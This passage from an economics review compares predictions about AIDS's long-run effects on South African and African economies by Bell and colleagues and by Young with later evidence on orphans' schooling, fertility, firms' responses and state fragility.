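Bell and colleagues took their death rates from a South African demographic forecast for 2010. Among people who reached 20, 62 percent of men and 71 percent of women would die before 50, up from 18 and 10 percent in 1990. Counting only deaths before 40, the share of children in nuclear families who would keep both parents would fall from 86 to 29 percent, and the share who would lose both would rise from under 1 to 19 percent. Bell and colleagues treated the 2010 rates as permanent and ran the model three times.

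| | No AIDS: human capital per adult | No AIDS: children's schooling | AIDS, pessimism from 1990: human capital | AIDS, pessimism from 1990: schooling | AIDS, pessimism from 2020: human capital | AIDS, pessimism from 2020: schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.14 | 64% | 3.14 | 20% | 3.14 | 68% |
| 2020 | 4.32 | 97% | 2.01 | none | 4.52 | 39% |
| 2050 | 7.86 | 100% | 1.00 | none | 3.80 | 29% |
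| 2080 | 13.85 | 100% | 1.00 | none | 2.78 | 14% |

"Pessimism" here means that parents expect their children to face the same adult death rates as they do. If parents are pessimistic from the start, the time children spend in school falls at once to a fifth of childhood, and a generation later schooling stops entirely. By 2080 family income is 86 percent below the no-AIDS baseline. This is the collapse within three generations that Bell and colleagues predicted in 2003.

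In the last two columns, parents take a generation to revise their expectations, and the economy looks healthy for thirty years. Adults in 2020 have slightly more human capital than they would have had without AIDS. The decline starts later and is slower, and adults in 2080 still have a little more human capital than adults had in 1960.

In 1990, the families in the two AIDS runs differ only in their beliefs. They suffer the same deaths, and each surviving couple raises nearly nine children instead of three or four. Yet schooling is 20 percent in one run and 68 percent in the other, which is higher than without AIDS. So in this version of the model, schooling falls because parents expect their children to die young, and the deaths of parents do not reduce it by themselves. Bell and colleagues also appear to have kept z at 0.818 throughout, since that value reproduces their AIDS figures almost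 exactly, although they argued that couples caring for so many children would surely raise them less well at some point. Orphanhood was their main reason for building the model, but it contributes little to the collapse.

In a separate theoretical paper, Bell and Gersbach found that campaigns to raise awareness of the disease could trigger a collapse by making parents pessimistic. They also found that pooling the care of orphans could either prevent a collapse or cause one, depending on where the economy starts, how large the shock is and how long it lasts. When a group shares the burden, its weaker families may stay above the threshold, or the whole group may fall below it.

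The same parameters imply that, starting from 1990, human capital keeps growing as long as parents expect more than about 60 percent of 20-year-olds to reach 50. Bell and colleagues assumed about 34 percent. Haacker's 2004 death rate for South Africa, 2.3 percent a year, would leave about half of them alive after thirty years. That is still below the threshold, so the model predicts collapse even without the most extreme forecast of deaths, but only if the deaths continue for generations and parents expect them to.

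The projected collapse therefore depends on the epidemic staying at its forecast peak, nobody intervening and parents responding as the model assumes. Bell and colleagues did not think it inevitable, and much of their work is about how to prevent it. With pooled care, a government spending about 4.5 percent of GDP on fighting the epidemic in 1990, and 3.6 percent from 2020, would bring adult death rates almost back to normal. Human capital in 2080 would then be only about 12 percent below the baseline.

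If pooling broke down, families would lose the insurance that the extended family provides, and the government would also have to support single parents and orphans with taxes on two-parent families. In the model, the economy would still not collapse, but full schooling would not arrive until 2080, and human capital would be less than half its baseline level.

In a later, somewhat milder version, *The Long-Run Economic Costs of AIDS*, Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach (2006) projected that without intervention the economy could shrink to half its size in about four generations. They estimated that preventing this would cost about 4 percent of GDP.

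### Young's "gift of the dying"

Young's *The Gift of the Dying* (2004), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2005, reached the opposite conclusion about South Africa. Young was inspired by the Black Death, which had halved Britain's population by 1377. Unlike Bloom and Mahal, he relied on historians who argued that wages stayed high through the fifteenth century, partly because high pay drew women into work and led them to have fewer children, which kept labour scarce.

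Young built this feedback into a Solow model with a fixed saving rate of 17.5 percent. Couples in the model choose how many children to have, how much schooling to give them and how many hours to work, an approach Gary Becker pioneered. Young estimated those choices from two South African household surveys, from 1995 and 1998. When wages rise by 1 percent, men work 0.17 percent more, women work 0.44 percent more, and births fall by 0.35 percent. Better-paid mothers also have better-educated children.

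HIV also reduces births directly. Young estimated this effect by comparing women's past births with infection rates among pregnant women of the same age in the same years. At the 25 percent prevalence that South African clinics recorded in 2000, his estimate implies about a third fewer births. He attributed this mostly to people avoiding unprotected sex, though infection also makes it harder for women to conceive and carry a child.

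This was the most fragile number in the model. HIV prevalence rose year after year in the 1990s, so any other gradual cause of falling births could look like an effect of HIV. When Young allowed for this with more flexible time trends, the implied fall in births at 25 percent prevalence ranged from 16 to 52 percent. He found this reassuring because his own figure lies near the middle, but such a wide range also shows that the data left the size of the effect very uncertain. Other economists disputed the effect, and *HIV and Fertility Revisited* (Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan, 2010) re-examined it, starting from Young's estimate.

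Young assumed that infections would fall to zero over the fifty years after 2000, and that infected adults would die as quickly as they do without drugs. Under these assumptions, about 18 million people would die. He also assumed that whenever AIDS killed one parent, it killed both at once, and that their children left school that day and never returned. Orphans born after 2005 would get only a fifth of the usual schooling. Young thought these assumptions about orphans were much too harsh, given the small effects researchers had measured, and used them to set an upper limit on the damage.

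He compared a path without HIV with four versions of the epidemic. The last column of the table shows how much the country could raise every generation's living standards above the no-HIV path if it saved more in good years and less in bad ones.

| Scenario | What Young assumed | Income per person, compared with no HIV | Possible permanent change in living standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline epidemic | Births fall, orphans leave school, households respond to higher wages | Higher for about 50 years, then slightly lower | +5.6% |
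| Full education | As in the baseline, but orphans keep their schooling | Higher throughout | +6.6% |
| No response to wages | As in the baseline, but households ignore the change in wages | A smaller gain, then considerably lower | +4.3% |
| No effect on births | Households ignore the change in wages, and HIV does not reduce births | Lower from the start, about a quarter lower in the long run | −3.0% |

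In the baseline of Young's model, pay for a given amount of skill is 11 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without HIV. Capital receives 38 percent of income in the model, so this wage gain implies about 32 percent more capital per unit of labour. The same mechanism raised income in the standard Solow forecasts, but here it is stronger and lasts longer because the epidemic removes future workers as well as present ones. Wages take about sixty years to return to the path without HIV.

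Income per person falls back sooner than wages do, because the orphans of the early decades grow up with little schooling and have larger, less educated families. People born in 1995 lose about a year and a half of schooling on average. If orphans stay in school, this effect disappears, and higher wages lead to smaller and better-educated families, which keep wages high.

Young called the emphasis on income per person "a particularly calloused notion of 'welfare'" because it ignores the dead and the children who were never born. In his projection, South Africa's population reaches about 110 million in 2050 without HIV, but stays below 50 million for almost fifty years with it. Income per person in 2050 is about the same on both paths, so total output with HIV would be less than half of what it would be without it.

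### What separates the two results

The most basic difference is that Bell and colleagues left out capital and made output proportional to human capital. When workers die in their model, the survivors don't have more machines and land each to work with, and wages for a given level of skill never rise. Bell and colleagues left capital out because they thought earlier economists had paid too much attention to the benefits of slower population growth. Without it, their model could not have produced a gain like Young's, whatever happened to families.

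Young's result depends on HIV reducing births. The last two rows of his table differ only in whether it does, and removing this effect changes the possible change in living standards from a 4.3 percent gain to a 3 percent loss. The last row also leaves out households' response to wages, which the baseline includes, so the gap between the baseline and the last row is only partly due to HIV's direct effect on births.

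Bell and colleagues kept births at about three per couple with or without AIDS, but adding Young's birth effect to their model would hardly change its results. If couples had a third fewer children, the same equations would give schooling of about 17 percent in 1990 in the pessimistic run, instead of 20. Fewer children cost less to educate, but parents also have fewer surviving children to value, and the model has no capital for a smaller generation to share.

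The two studies also model the loss of schooling differently. Young wrote that the effect of fewer births dominates even under "extremely pessimistic assumptions" about education. But those assumptions apply only to orphans. About a quarter of the surviving children born in 1995 would lose their parents before finishing school, and only 5 percent of those born in 2045. Everyone else gets as much schooling as before, or more when their mothers earn more. In the run by Bell and colleagues that ends in collapse, every child loses most of their schooling, even if their parents are alive, a more severe loss than any Young tested.

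The two models disagree about why parents send children to school. Young treated schooling mainly as something parents want for its own sake and buy more of when they can afford it, so a shorter life expectancy for the child makes no difference. In the other model schooling is an investment, so parents buy much less of it if they think the child may die at 35. Young defended his view by noting that South African enrolment had held up so far. That was reasonable evidence against the collapsing run, in which parents become pessimistic immediately and schooling falls by two thirds in the first generation. It was much weaker evidence against the version in which parents become pessimistic only after 2020, since schooling in that version does not fall until then.

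The studies also assume epidemics of different lengths, and the length matters more in a model with a poverty trap. In Young's model, infections end by 2050, while in the other model the AIDS death rates last forever. If AIDS had ended in 2020 in the run where parents were slow to lose hope, adults would have had 4.52 units of human capital, far above the normal threshold of a little over 2, and growth would have resumed. In the run where parents lost hope at once, adults would have had 2.01 units, just below the threshold, and schooling would have continued to decline slowly even after the disease was gone. Young's economy has no such threshold, so it eventually returns towards the path without HIV, though lost schooling can slow the return for a century.

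Both teams knew about antiretroviral drugs, but neither included the spread of treatment in its main projections. Bell and colleagues counted treatment among the measures a government might take, and Young calculated that South Africa could afford about $8,800 a year for each AIDS patient out of the epidemic's economic gains. The more recent *AIDS, human capital and development* includes treatment in a human-capital model of African countries, and attributes a significant rise in output to the spread of treatment since the mid-2000s.

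### Adding schooling to a model with capital

In *The Impact of AIDS on Development in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Azomahou, Boucekkine and Diene (2010) extended Cuddington and Hancock's model to study what happens in South Africa when shorter lives reduce skills in an economy that also has capital. In the original model, workers' productivity depended only on age and, with the parameters used, peaked at 60, an age that many Africans no longer reached. Azomahou and colleagues made productivity depend on life expectancy at birth as well, to capture the effect of shorter lives on schooling, which economists call the Ben-Porath mechanism.

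They tried a range of strengths for this link instead of estimating it, from 0, where life expectancy has no effect on productivity, to 1, where the part of productivity that comes with experience changes in proportion to life expectancy. They took saving rates from Freire, extended them to 2050, and assumed, as most demographers did, that AIDS would not reduce births enough to matter. The table shows how much AIDS lowers growth in income per person over each decade.

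| Decade ending | No link from life expectancy to productivity | Strongest link |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.85% | 0.87% |
| 2020 | 0.86% | 0.89% |
| 2030 | 2.65% | 2.78% |
| 2040 | 2.87% | 3.18% |
| 2050 | 2.65% | 2.84% |

The loss triples after 2020, and Azomahou and colleagues argued that this could reconcile some economists' findings of little effect with others' predictions of ruin. But over the five decades, the losses add up to an income per person about 10 percent below the baseline in 2050, which is substantial but closer to the larger Solow estimates than to collapse.

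Schooling also contributes very little to the gain in income. Without any link between life expectancy and productivity, the gain is still almost 10 percent, so the link adds less than one percentage point. The paper acknowledges that the fall in the working population was by far the main cause of the jump after 2020. The link is weak partly by design, since it changes only how productivity rises with age and leaves growth in total factor productivity fixed at 1.2 percent a year. A model in which parents stop sending children to school altogether would give a very different answer.

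The timing depends on their demographic projections. They extrapolated life expectancy from the years when it was falling, which gave about 46 years for women and 47 or 48 for men in 2015. They also projected that 13 percent of adults would still be living with HIV in 2050. Azomahou, Boucekkine and Diene (2016), in *HIV/AIDS and Development*, reported the same pattern in a revised model, with a stable gap until 2020 and a sharp increase afterward.

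## What happened to schooling and births?

Orphans lost much less schooling than Young had assumed, but children whose parents were alive also lost some, which he had not allowed for. Women with HIV had fewer children, and studies that separated infected from uninfected women found no clear change in births among the uninfected. Bell and colleagues were right that parents would respond to the risk of early death, but real parents responded far less than those in their model of a collapsing economy.

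### How much schooling did orphans lose?

Comparing orphans with other children without adjusting for age can make orphans look better schooled than they are. Orphans are older on average, because a 14-year-old has had more years in which to lose a parent than a 6-year-old, and in most of Africa in the 1990s many children started school late.

*Orphans in Africa* (Case, Paxson and Ableidinger, 2004) compared orphans with non-orphans in the same household, adjusting for age and sex. It used 19 Demographic and Health Surveys conducted in ten African countries between 1992 and 2000. These surveys ask families nearly identical questions across countries. In the sample, 66 percent of children aged 6 to 14 were in school, and orphans were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be in school than non-orphans. The gap was 3.8 points for children who had lost only their mother, 4.9 for those who had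 lost only their father, and 15.2 for those who had lost both. Without the adjustment for age and sex, children who had lost both parents looked more likely to be in school than non-orphans in 7 of the 19 surveys.

Case and colleagues found that much of the gap in schooling depended on who was raising the child. Orphans were more likely to live with distant relatives or unrelated adults, who sent them to school less often. Poverty does not explain the gap. Children who had lost only their father lived in the poorest households, but the gap was largest for those who had lost both parents, whose new households were no poorer than average. These surveys missed children living in orphanages or on the street, so the figures leave out the worst-off orphans.

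*Orphans and Schooling in Africa* (Evans and Miguel, 2005) followed more than 20,000 children in the Busia district of western Kenya for nearly five years. All had two living parents at the start. Fieldworkers made unannounced visits to 75 primary schools and recorded who was there, a better measure than asking parents. After a parent died, a child's school participation fell by 5 percentage points on average, 9 if the mother died and 4 if the father died. Participation began to fall before the death, presumably because the parent was ill. Comparing orphans with non-orphans without following each child over time gave a smaller effect, so surveys taken at a single date probably understate the loss.

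*The Long-run Impact of Orphanhood* (De Weerdt, Beegle and Dercon, 2007) is the longest follow-up. It traced 718 children in north-western Tanzania who were first interviewed between 1991 and 1994, before any were orphaned. By 2004 they were adults, and 19 percent had lost a parent before turning 15. Those who had lost their mother were 2 centimetres shorter, had a year less schooling and consumed 8.5 percent less than similar people whose mothers had lived. *Orphanhood and Critical Periods in Children's Human Capital Formation* (Hagen, Barsbai and Trofimenko) studied the same region and found that the damage depended on the child's age. Children who lost the parent of their own sex before their teens lost the most height.

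Other researchers found even smaller effects. *'Once upon a time …'*, an article on childhood poverty in southern Africa, describes a South African cohort in which orphans did about as well as the children they lived with on most measures of education, health and work, although those who had lost their fathers were more likely to be behind in school. In Ethiopia the differences were small and sometimes favoured orphans.

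Young had checked the schooling loss he assumed against a South African survey. In it, young people who had lost both parents had about 10 percent less schooling than those who had lost neither. The table compares the measured losses with his assumption.

| Children compared | Schooling lost |
|---|---|
| Orphans born after 2005, as assumed in Young's baseline | 80% |
| Both parents dead, ten countries (Case and colleagues) | about 23% |
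| Both parents dead, South Africa (Young's own estimate) | about 10% |
| Any parent dead, ten countries (Case and colleagues) | about 10% |
| One parent dead, Kenya (Evans and Miguel) | about 6% |

Even the largest measured loss of schooling is less than a third of the one Young assumed. Young meant his figure as an upper limit, so this doesn't undermine his argument, but his more optimistic version, in which orphans lose no schooling, was closer to what happened to orphans.

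The evidence partly supports Bell and colleagues' assumptions about orphans. Their model gives no schooling to a full orphan whom nobody supports, but about half of the children who had lost both parents were in school, because somebody took them in. Their main projections instead assumed that families would share the care of orphans and treat all children equally. The first assumption mostly held up. Haacker reported a projection that orphans would rise from 13 to 19 percent of South African children between 2003 and 2010, and Ardington, studying the schooling of South Africa's orphans, found no systematic decline in how well families coped as the numbers grew. In Busia, children in communities with many orphans attended school as often as children elsewhere. Case and colleagues found that taking in an orphan did not generally keep the household's own children out of school. But treatment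 was not equal, since orphans went to school less than the children they lived with.

In Bell and colleagues' equation, a child's skills depend on what parents pass on directly as well as on schooling. Suppose each parent has 1.5 units of human capital and the child spends half of childhood in school. With the equation's transmission factor of about 0.8, the child grows up with 2.2 units if both parents live and 1.6 if one dies, or 27 percent less. The consumption gap in Tanzania was 8.5 percent, including the effect of the lost year of school. Consumption is an imperfect measure of skill, partly because adults share what they have with a spouse. Still, a gap this small suggests that other adults made up for much of what the missing parent would have taught.

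### Did the risk of dying young keep children out of school?

Most children in the worst-affected countries still had both parents, so a small change in how much schooling their families chose could affect total schooling more than a large loss among orphans. For each year of school, a family pays fees and gives up the child's work. The child can earn more later as a result, but only if they live long enough.

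Suppose an extra year of school raises earnings by $100 a year over forty years of work, and a family values each year's earnings 5 percent less than the previous year's. If 0.3 percent of workers die each year, roughly the rate for South Africans aged 15 to 49 without AIDS, the extra year is worth about $1,640 at the start of the child's working life. If 2.3 percent die each year, the rate for that group in 2004, it is worth about $1,260. If the year of school cost the family $1,500, they would pay for it at the lower death rate but not at the higher one.

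Fortson (2007), in *Mortality Risk and Human Capital Investment*, looked for this response in seven countries where surveyors had tested adults for HIV in their homes. She compared people born before 1980, who had mostly finished school before the virus was widespread, with people born later, and found that schooling improved less in areas with more HIV. She estimated that children in an area with 10 percent prevalence completed about half a year less schooling than children in an area without HIV, in countries where adults averaged 4.8 years. Schooling had followed similar trends in both kinds of area before the epidemic, so the difference is less likely to have existed already. She calculated that the fear of early death alone would reduce schooling by about 0.3 years, somewhat less than the reduction she measured.

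The loss in schooling remained when Fortson left out orphans, and also when she left out households where somebody had tested positive for HIV, so neither parents' deaths nor the need to nurse the sick could account for it. In her published article (2011), she extended the analysis to fifteen countries and again found that schooling fell relatively more where HIV was more common.

*The Impact of HIV/Aids on Human Capital Investment in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Chicoine, Lyons and Sahue, 2020) reproduced her main result and extended it to 30 countries and 1.3 million people. On average, 10 percent prevalence reduced schooling by about a third of a year and made children 7 percentage points less likely ever to start school. Children with two living parents fell behind at school about as much as children in general. There was no clear effect on anyone born before 1987. Children born in 1987 turned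 six in 1993, when the danger was becoming visible, and each group born after them lost more schooling. Dating the epidemic's effect from the 1987 births instead of the 1980 births raised the estimated loss at 10 percent prevalence to about 0.9 years.

The two studies disagree about which sex was affected more. Fortson found a bigger effect on males, and argued that this counted against a shortage of teachers or family money as the cause. She noted that if family money mattered differently for the two sexes, girls would probably lose more. Chicoine and colleagues found a bigger effect on females. They argued that the difference between the sexes still made a shortage of teachers unlikely. But their result makes family poverty a more plausible part of the explanation than Fortson's did.

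Evidence from national data is weaker. In *Male circumcision and AIDS*, Ahuja, Wendell and Werker compared African countries with different circumcision rates up to 2005 and found weak evidence that AIDS had slowed gains in youth literacy. They used circumcision rates because circumcision had cut men's risk of HIV by 48 to 60 percent in three randomised trials, and countries where few men are circumcised have much more HIV for reasons that have little to do with their economies.

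Young had rejected the mechanism because South African enrolment held steady, with 96 percent of children aged 7 to 15 in school in 1996 and 97 percent in 2003. But among South Africans aged 16 to 20, enrolment fell from 77 to 72 percent over the same years. The losses that Chicoine and colleagues measured were also mainly among children who never started school. South Africa had very few of those, so its steady enrolment is weak evidence about countries where a quarter of people never went to school.

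In Bell and colleagues' worst run, schooling in the first generation falls from 64 to 20 percent of childhood, a loss of about five years. The measured effects, scaled up to South Africa's estimated HIV prevalence of 21.5 percent, imply a loss of 0.7 to 1.9 years. This scaling is an extrapolation, because most of the surveyed areas had far lower prevalence. Bell and colleagues also assumed higher death rates than South Africa had in 2004. Even so, they got the direction of parents' response right but made it several times too strong, at least in the run where parents lose hope at once. Their slower run, in which schooling collapses later, can't be tested because the deaths did not continue for generations.

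In Young's model, the two errors partly offset each other. It greatly overstated how much schooling orphans lost and assumed that everyone else lost none. Averaged over everyone born in 1995, his baseline loss was about a year and a half of schooling, within the 0.7 to 1.9 years that the later estimates imply for South Africa. So his baseline may have been a reasonable guess at the total loss at the height of the epidemic, even though it assigned nearly all of that loss to the wrong children.

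### What happened to schooling when treatment arrived?

If parents were keeping children out of school because they expected early deaths, drugs that prevented those deaths should have brought children back. In the 30 countries that Chicoine and colleagues studied, the share of people with HIV who had treatment rose from less than 1 percent in 2003 to more than 18 percent in 2009 and more than half in 2015. The effect of HIV on whether a child ever started school was largest for children born in 2001. For children born in 2008, it was less than 30 percent as large and no longer statistically significant.

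This is a promising pattern, but many other things changed in African schools over those years, and some of the youngest children in the sample may not have started school yet. *The impact of AIDS treatment on savings and human capital investment* (Baranov and Kohler, 2018) isolates the cause better by comparing places and years in Malawi with and without ART. Where ART was available, people saved more, spent more on their children and kept them in school longer. The response was particularly strong among people who did not have HIV, so it did not come from patients recovering and going back to work. Baranov and Kohler attributed it to people's beliefs, since those living near treatment thought they were less likely to die.

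This supports Bell and colleagues' view that expectations drive schooling. It also shows that expectations can recover within a few years, while a generation in their model lasts thirty years. Children who missed school around 2000 mostly did not make it up later, but their younger siblings did not have to miss school too.

### Did people have fewer children?

Young's forecast of higher incomes depended on births falling by about a third at 25 percent prevalence, mostly because people would avoid unprotected sex. Infection also reduces fertility directly. Young cites field studies in which women with HIV had about half as many births as other women, though most of the infected women had no symptoms and did not know they had the virus.

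That biological effect is too small to produce Young's estimate. If a quarter of women have HIV and each has half as many children, total births fall by only about 12 percent. For births to fall by a third, uninfected women would also have to have about 28 percent fewer children, so his result needed a large change in behaviour among uninfected people. He ran versions of the model that separated the two effects and got similar results, but these kept the same total fall in births.

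Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan reanalyzed Young's South African data using only 1990 to 1998, the years with actual HIV measurements. They found that more HIV went with more births, the opposite of Young's result, and when they put the new estimate into his model, future generations were worse off. South African births had already been falling for other reasons, including the country's long-running shift to smaller families and the end of apartheid, and Young's estimate may have picked up some of that decline. Nine years of data from one country can't establish that HIV increases births, but the reversal shows how much Young's estimate depended on the years he used.

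In theory, parents who expect to lose some of their children may have more of them as insurance and spend less on educating each one. Kalemli-Ozcan (2012), in *AIDS, "Reversal" of the Demographic Transition and Economic Development*, tested this with African data from 1985 to 2000. Countries with more HIV had higher birth rates, but they may also have differed in many other ways. When she looked at changes within each country over time, the estimated effect on births was sometimes positive, sometimes negative, and mostly too small to distinguish from zero.

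These researchers all compared births with infection rates for whole groups of women, which cannot show which women were having fewer children. Later surveys tested individual women for HIV, so Juhn, Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan (2008), in *HIV and Fertility in Africa*, could separate infected women from uninfected ones. Women with HIV had significantly fewer children. Uninfected women had about as many children in communities with a lot of HIV as in communities with little, contrary to what Young's forecast required.

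Marital status accounts for some of the difference in births between infected and uninfected women. Juhn and colleagues report that 29 percent of the women with HIV were widowed, separated or divorced, against 7 percent of the women without it, and women living without a partner have fewer children. Widowhood is partly a consequence of the epidemic, so it belongs in a forecast of births, but Young had a different cause in mind, the fear of infection.

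Ahuja and colleagues are the main exception. Their comparison based on circumcision gave "suggestive, though hardly conclusive" evidence that AIDS had reduced births. A modest fall would fit the survey evidence, because lower fertility among infected women would be enough to cause one. Young also pointed to the 2001 South African census, which counted fewer young children than teenagers, as his model had projected. He acknowledged that census takers tend to miss young children, and even a real fall in births would not show that HIV had caused it.

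The biological effect is therefore well supported. The large change in behaviour among uninfected people probably did not happen, though the national data leave some room for dispute. Bell and colleagues' results hardly depend on births, so this made little difference to them. The demographers who used the same birth rates in projections with and without AIDS were only slightly wrong.

Young's result depended heavily on the fall in births. When households ignored the change in wages, his model gave a 4.3 percent gain in living standards with the fall and a 3 percent loss without it. The biological effect alone is a little over a third of the fall he assumed, and interpolating between his two results gives almost no change in living standards. This is a rough calculation, not a rerun of his model, but it suggests that with a better estimate of births, the best-known forecast of an economic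 gain from AIDS would have shown almost no effect.

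## Did AIDS weaken firms and governments as predicted?

Most growth models left out the damage AIDS could do to institutions. In a Solow forecast, courts, tax offices and clinics keep working however many people die, unless the forecaster lowers productivity by hand. Other writers predicted that the epidemic would weaken these institutions until some states failed. By about 2010, researchers had found no state that had collapsed because of AIDS, but they had found damage in households, small firms and town councils, where national statistics rarely show it.

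### The predicted chain

In 2004 Haacker explained how AIDS could weaken governments. Officials fall ill and die, and their offices work more slowly, especially where governments are slow to fill posts. A village may depend on a single nurse or teacher, so one death can interrupt the service for a long time. Public budgets come under strain at the same time. Experienced politicians die, citizens lose patience, and crime and unrest increase. He added that AIDS could help start or prolong a civil war in a fragile country, drawing on World Bank research that linked civil war to economic decline, low and unequal incomes, and dependence on exports of raw materials.

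Directly after this passage, Haacker warned that growth models might not be structurally stable. If government and social order can break down, saving, investment and productivity can all decline together, and a forecaster can no longer assume that one effect will offset another. Haacker did not estimate how large such a breakdown would be, and acknowledged that his own growth calculations covered a narrower set of effects.

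The International Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, made a more dramatic prediction. Its report *HIV/AIDS as a Security Issue* (2001) opens by describing AIDS in Botswana as a war that has killed more than 100,000 people and wounded one adult in three. The Crisis Group thought AIDS could contribute to wars, though not cause them by itself. It argued that civil servants, teachers and police officers caught HIV more often than other people because they travelled for work and had steady pay to spend on sex. As they died and money ran short, citizens would stop relying on the state, and criminals, rebels or hostile neighbours would take advantage.

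These were mainstream views. Singer (2002) quotes Peter Piot, then head of UNAIDS, as saying that conflicts and AIDS "are linked like evil twins". In January 2000 the US National Intelligence Council warned that infectious disease could destabilise the worst-hit countries, and the UN Security Council debated AIDS the same month. Alex de Waal, who studies famine and conflict in Africa, also took a dark view in his early writing, but later judged it too pessimistic in The Cairo Review's *Governing a World with HIV and Aids*. He wrote that most such forecasters had argued from anecdotes and worst cases, and had rarely asked what might offset the damage.

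Both sides could cite history. At the IMF book launch in 2004, the economist Simon Johnson said that epidemics had regularly caused civilisations to collapse when societies failed to adapt. De Waal replied, in effect, that the Black Death barely figures in the political history of Europe. In his account, disease helped destroy states mainly when an invader was already attacking them, as in the Americas after 1492.

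### Checking the dated predictions

The International Crisis Group collected predictions with dates, so we can calculate the death rates they implied. The middle column below counts from 2001, or from 2000 for Malawi, where the estimate came from a study published that year.

| Prediction | Yearly loss it implies | AIDS deaths among people aged 15–49 in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa loses 10% of its teachers by 2005 | 2.6% | Zambia 1.4%, Ethiopia 0.4% |
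| AIDS kills 25–50% of Malawi's health workers by 2005 | 5.6–13% | Botswana 3.7% |
| The hardest-hit South African companies lose 40–50% of their staff by 2010 | 5.5–7.4% | South Africa 2.0% |

AIDS killed many teachers. The Crisis Group reported that 860,000 African primary school children lost a teacher to it in 1999, and that Zambian teachers were dying at nearly twice the rate of other adults. But the continent could have lost a tenth of its teachers in four years only if teachers everywhere had died at something like the Zambian rate. The Malawian range looks too high even for Botswana, where HIV was about twice as common. The South African prediction is possible for a mine where nearly half the workers had HIV, as one estimate at the time suggested, but we can learn little from it about ordinary employers.

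Comparing rates is weaker evidence than counting staff, since teachers and nurses may have died at higher rates than other adults. But Fortson also doubted that missing teachers explained the schooling children lost, as did Chicoine and colleagues.

The claims about armies rested on even less evidence. The Crisis Group repeated the claim that soldiers caught sexually transmitted diseases at two to five times the civilian rate, and cited estimates that 70 percent or more of some armies had HIV. In The Cairo Review, de Waal calls the higher rate among soldiers a "factoid" repeated in at least ten publications. Armies recruit mainly young men from the countryside, who have low rates of HIV, as the Ethiopian army's screening of recruits confirmed. Soldiers' rates do rise with years of service, but armies keep spare people because they expect to lose some in war. Many also quietly refused to enlist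 or promote men who tested positive, which kept the ranks healthier by leaving the problem to civilians.

### How firms passed on the cost

AIDS cost most firms less than the gloomier forecasters had expected. According to a 1999 study, the epidemic could make South African employers' wage bills as much as 15 percent higher by 2010. Haacker reports that Rosen and colleagues measured costs of 0.4 to 6.0 percent at six South African companies. Two companies in Côte d'Ivoire spent about 1 percent. In a 2004 survey of about a thousand South African companies, 39 percent said that AIDS had lowered productivity or increased absence, but fewer than 10 percent had noticed any effect on sales. AIDS came ninth out of ten in another 2004 survey of small and medium-sized firms' main worries.

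These surveys probably underestimate the damage because they leave out firms that had already closed. A small business may close when its owner or only accountant dies.

Firms also kept their costs down by shifting them to others. Rosen and Simon describe in *Shifting the burden* how employers cut benefits, replaced permanent staff with contract workers and sometimes secretly tested job applicants for HIV. Of 56 large South African employers surveyed in 1999, 44 had restructured their health benefits in the previous two years, mostly by making workers pay more. One company's in-house insurer cut its ceiling for HIV claims from 100,000 rand per family in 1997 to 15,000 in 1999.

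Pensions changed in the same direction. Under the older schemes, a company paid a dead worker's spouse a fixed income for life. Under the newer ones, the family got back only what the worker and employer had paid in, which was very little if the worker died at 32. The newer type made up 26 percent of South African retirement funds in 1992 and 71 percent in 2000. Families of contract workers often got nothing. At one company in KwaZulu-Natal, the province with the most HIV, a permanent worker's family received about 120,000 rand in death benefits on top of the pension savings, and a casual worker's family received none.

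AIDS was only one reason for these changes. South African firms in the 1990s also faced new labour laws, fast-rising medical costs and foreign competition, and Rosen and Simon think many would have cut benefits even without AIDS. The cuts had the same effect on a family losing its main earner, whatever the employer's motive.

Economists modelling South Africa had assumed that employers would be more generous. Nattrass (2002), in *AIDS, Growth and Distribution in South Africa*, notes that the ING Barings model had employers paying two thirds of the extra medical costs, while the Bureau for Economic Research's model had them paying half. Both models assumed that employers would pass half of their share on to customers. If firms avoided more of the cost than this, profits and investment would have held up better than the modellers expected, and workers' families would have done worse. These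 changes need not have much effect on GDP per person, so a forecast could be roughly right about average income but wrong about who bore the losses.

Nattrass raised another difficulty in 2003. South African employment had been falling sharply for a decade, and she thought it very likely that some firms were shedding unskilled workers because of AIDS. If so, the recent trends that modellers projected forward as their no-AIDS baseline already included some of the epidemic's effects, and comparisons with that baseline would understate the damage.

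Self-interest led firms to cut benefits, but it also led some of them to pay for treatment. In Haacker's example, a worker's death would cost the company $20,000, and drugs costing $1,000 a year delay it from the second year to the sixth. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the drugs cost the company $4,355 in present value and the delay saves it $5,239. Losing a casual worker with no benefits and little training costs a company almost nothing, so treating him would not save it money. Some companies limited the drugs to senior staff, while others treated everyone.

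### What families absorbed

In most of sub-Saharan Africa, formal insurance covered fewer than 10 percent of working-age people. Everyone else relied on public clinics and relatives. Haacker cites a study of Tanzania's Bukoba district in which AIDS directly affected 32 percent of households. A further 29 percent were fostering orphans, helping to nurse the sick or supporting survivors. In Soweto, a poor household's funeral cost about three and a half months' income, and family and friends paid 40 percent of it.

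This support often worked. Researchers who compared rural households in five countries found that those with a recent adult death did not always have fewer working-age adults, perhaps because new members had joined. In Soweto, affected households earned 27 percent less from work than others, but their total income was only 8 percent lower because disability grants and pensions made up much of the gap. Relatives also took in most orphans. But in rural Kenya, the death of a male household head reduced the net value of the family's crops by 68 percent, and the loss was concentrated among poorer families. Household surveys also miss families that broke up.

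### Did governments fail?

The most thorough test came from the AIDS, Security and Conflict Initiative, a research programme that ran from 2005 to 2009 and commissioned 29 studies. In its final report, *HIV/AIDS, Security and Conflict*, de Waal, Klot and colleagues found that countries with more HIV did not score as more fragile on the standard indices of state weakness. Of the nine countries with the highest HIV prevalence in 2007, only Zimbabwe was among the twenty most fragile states on any of three indices. Somalia, where prevalence was 0.5 percent, ranked as the most fragile state on two of them.

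That is enough to reject the prediction that AIDS would generally bring states down, but not to show that AIDS did governments no harm. Nathan Paxton compared 162 countries between 1990 and 2006 and found that civil war was associated with lower HIV prevalence than a country would otherwise have had. If war holds HIV down, the most fragile states will tend to have little HIV, which could easily hide a modest harm to governments in such a comparison. At least one other researcher found worse governance where HIV was more common.

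The indices are also coarse. For its index, the World Bank rates countries on sixteen aspects of policy and administration, including debt, trade and tax collection, to decide how much aid each can use well. The ratings mostly don't measure results, so a country with sensible policies could keep a good score while its nurses were dying.

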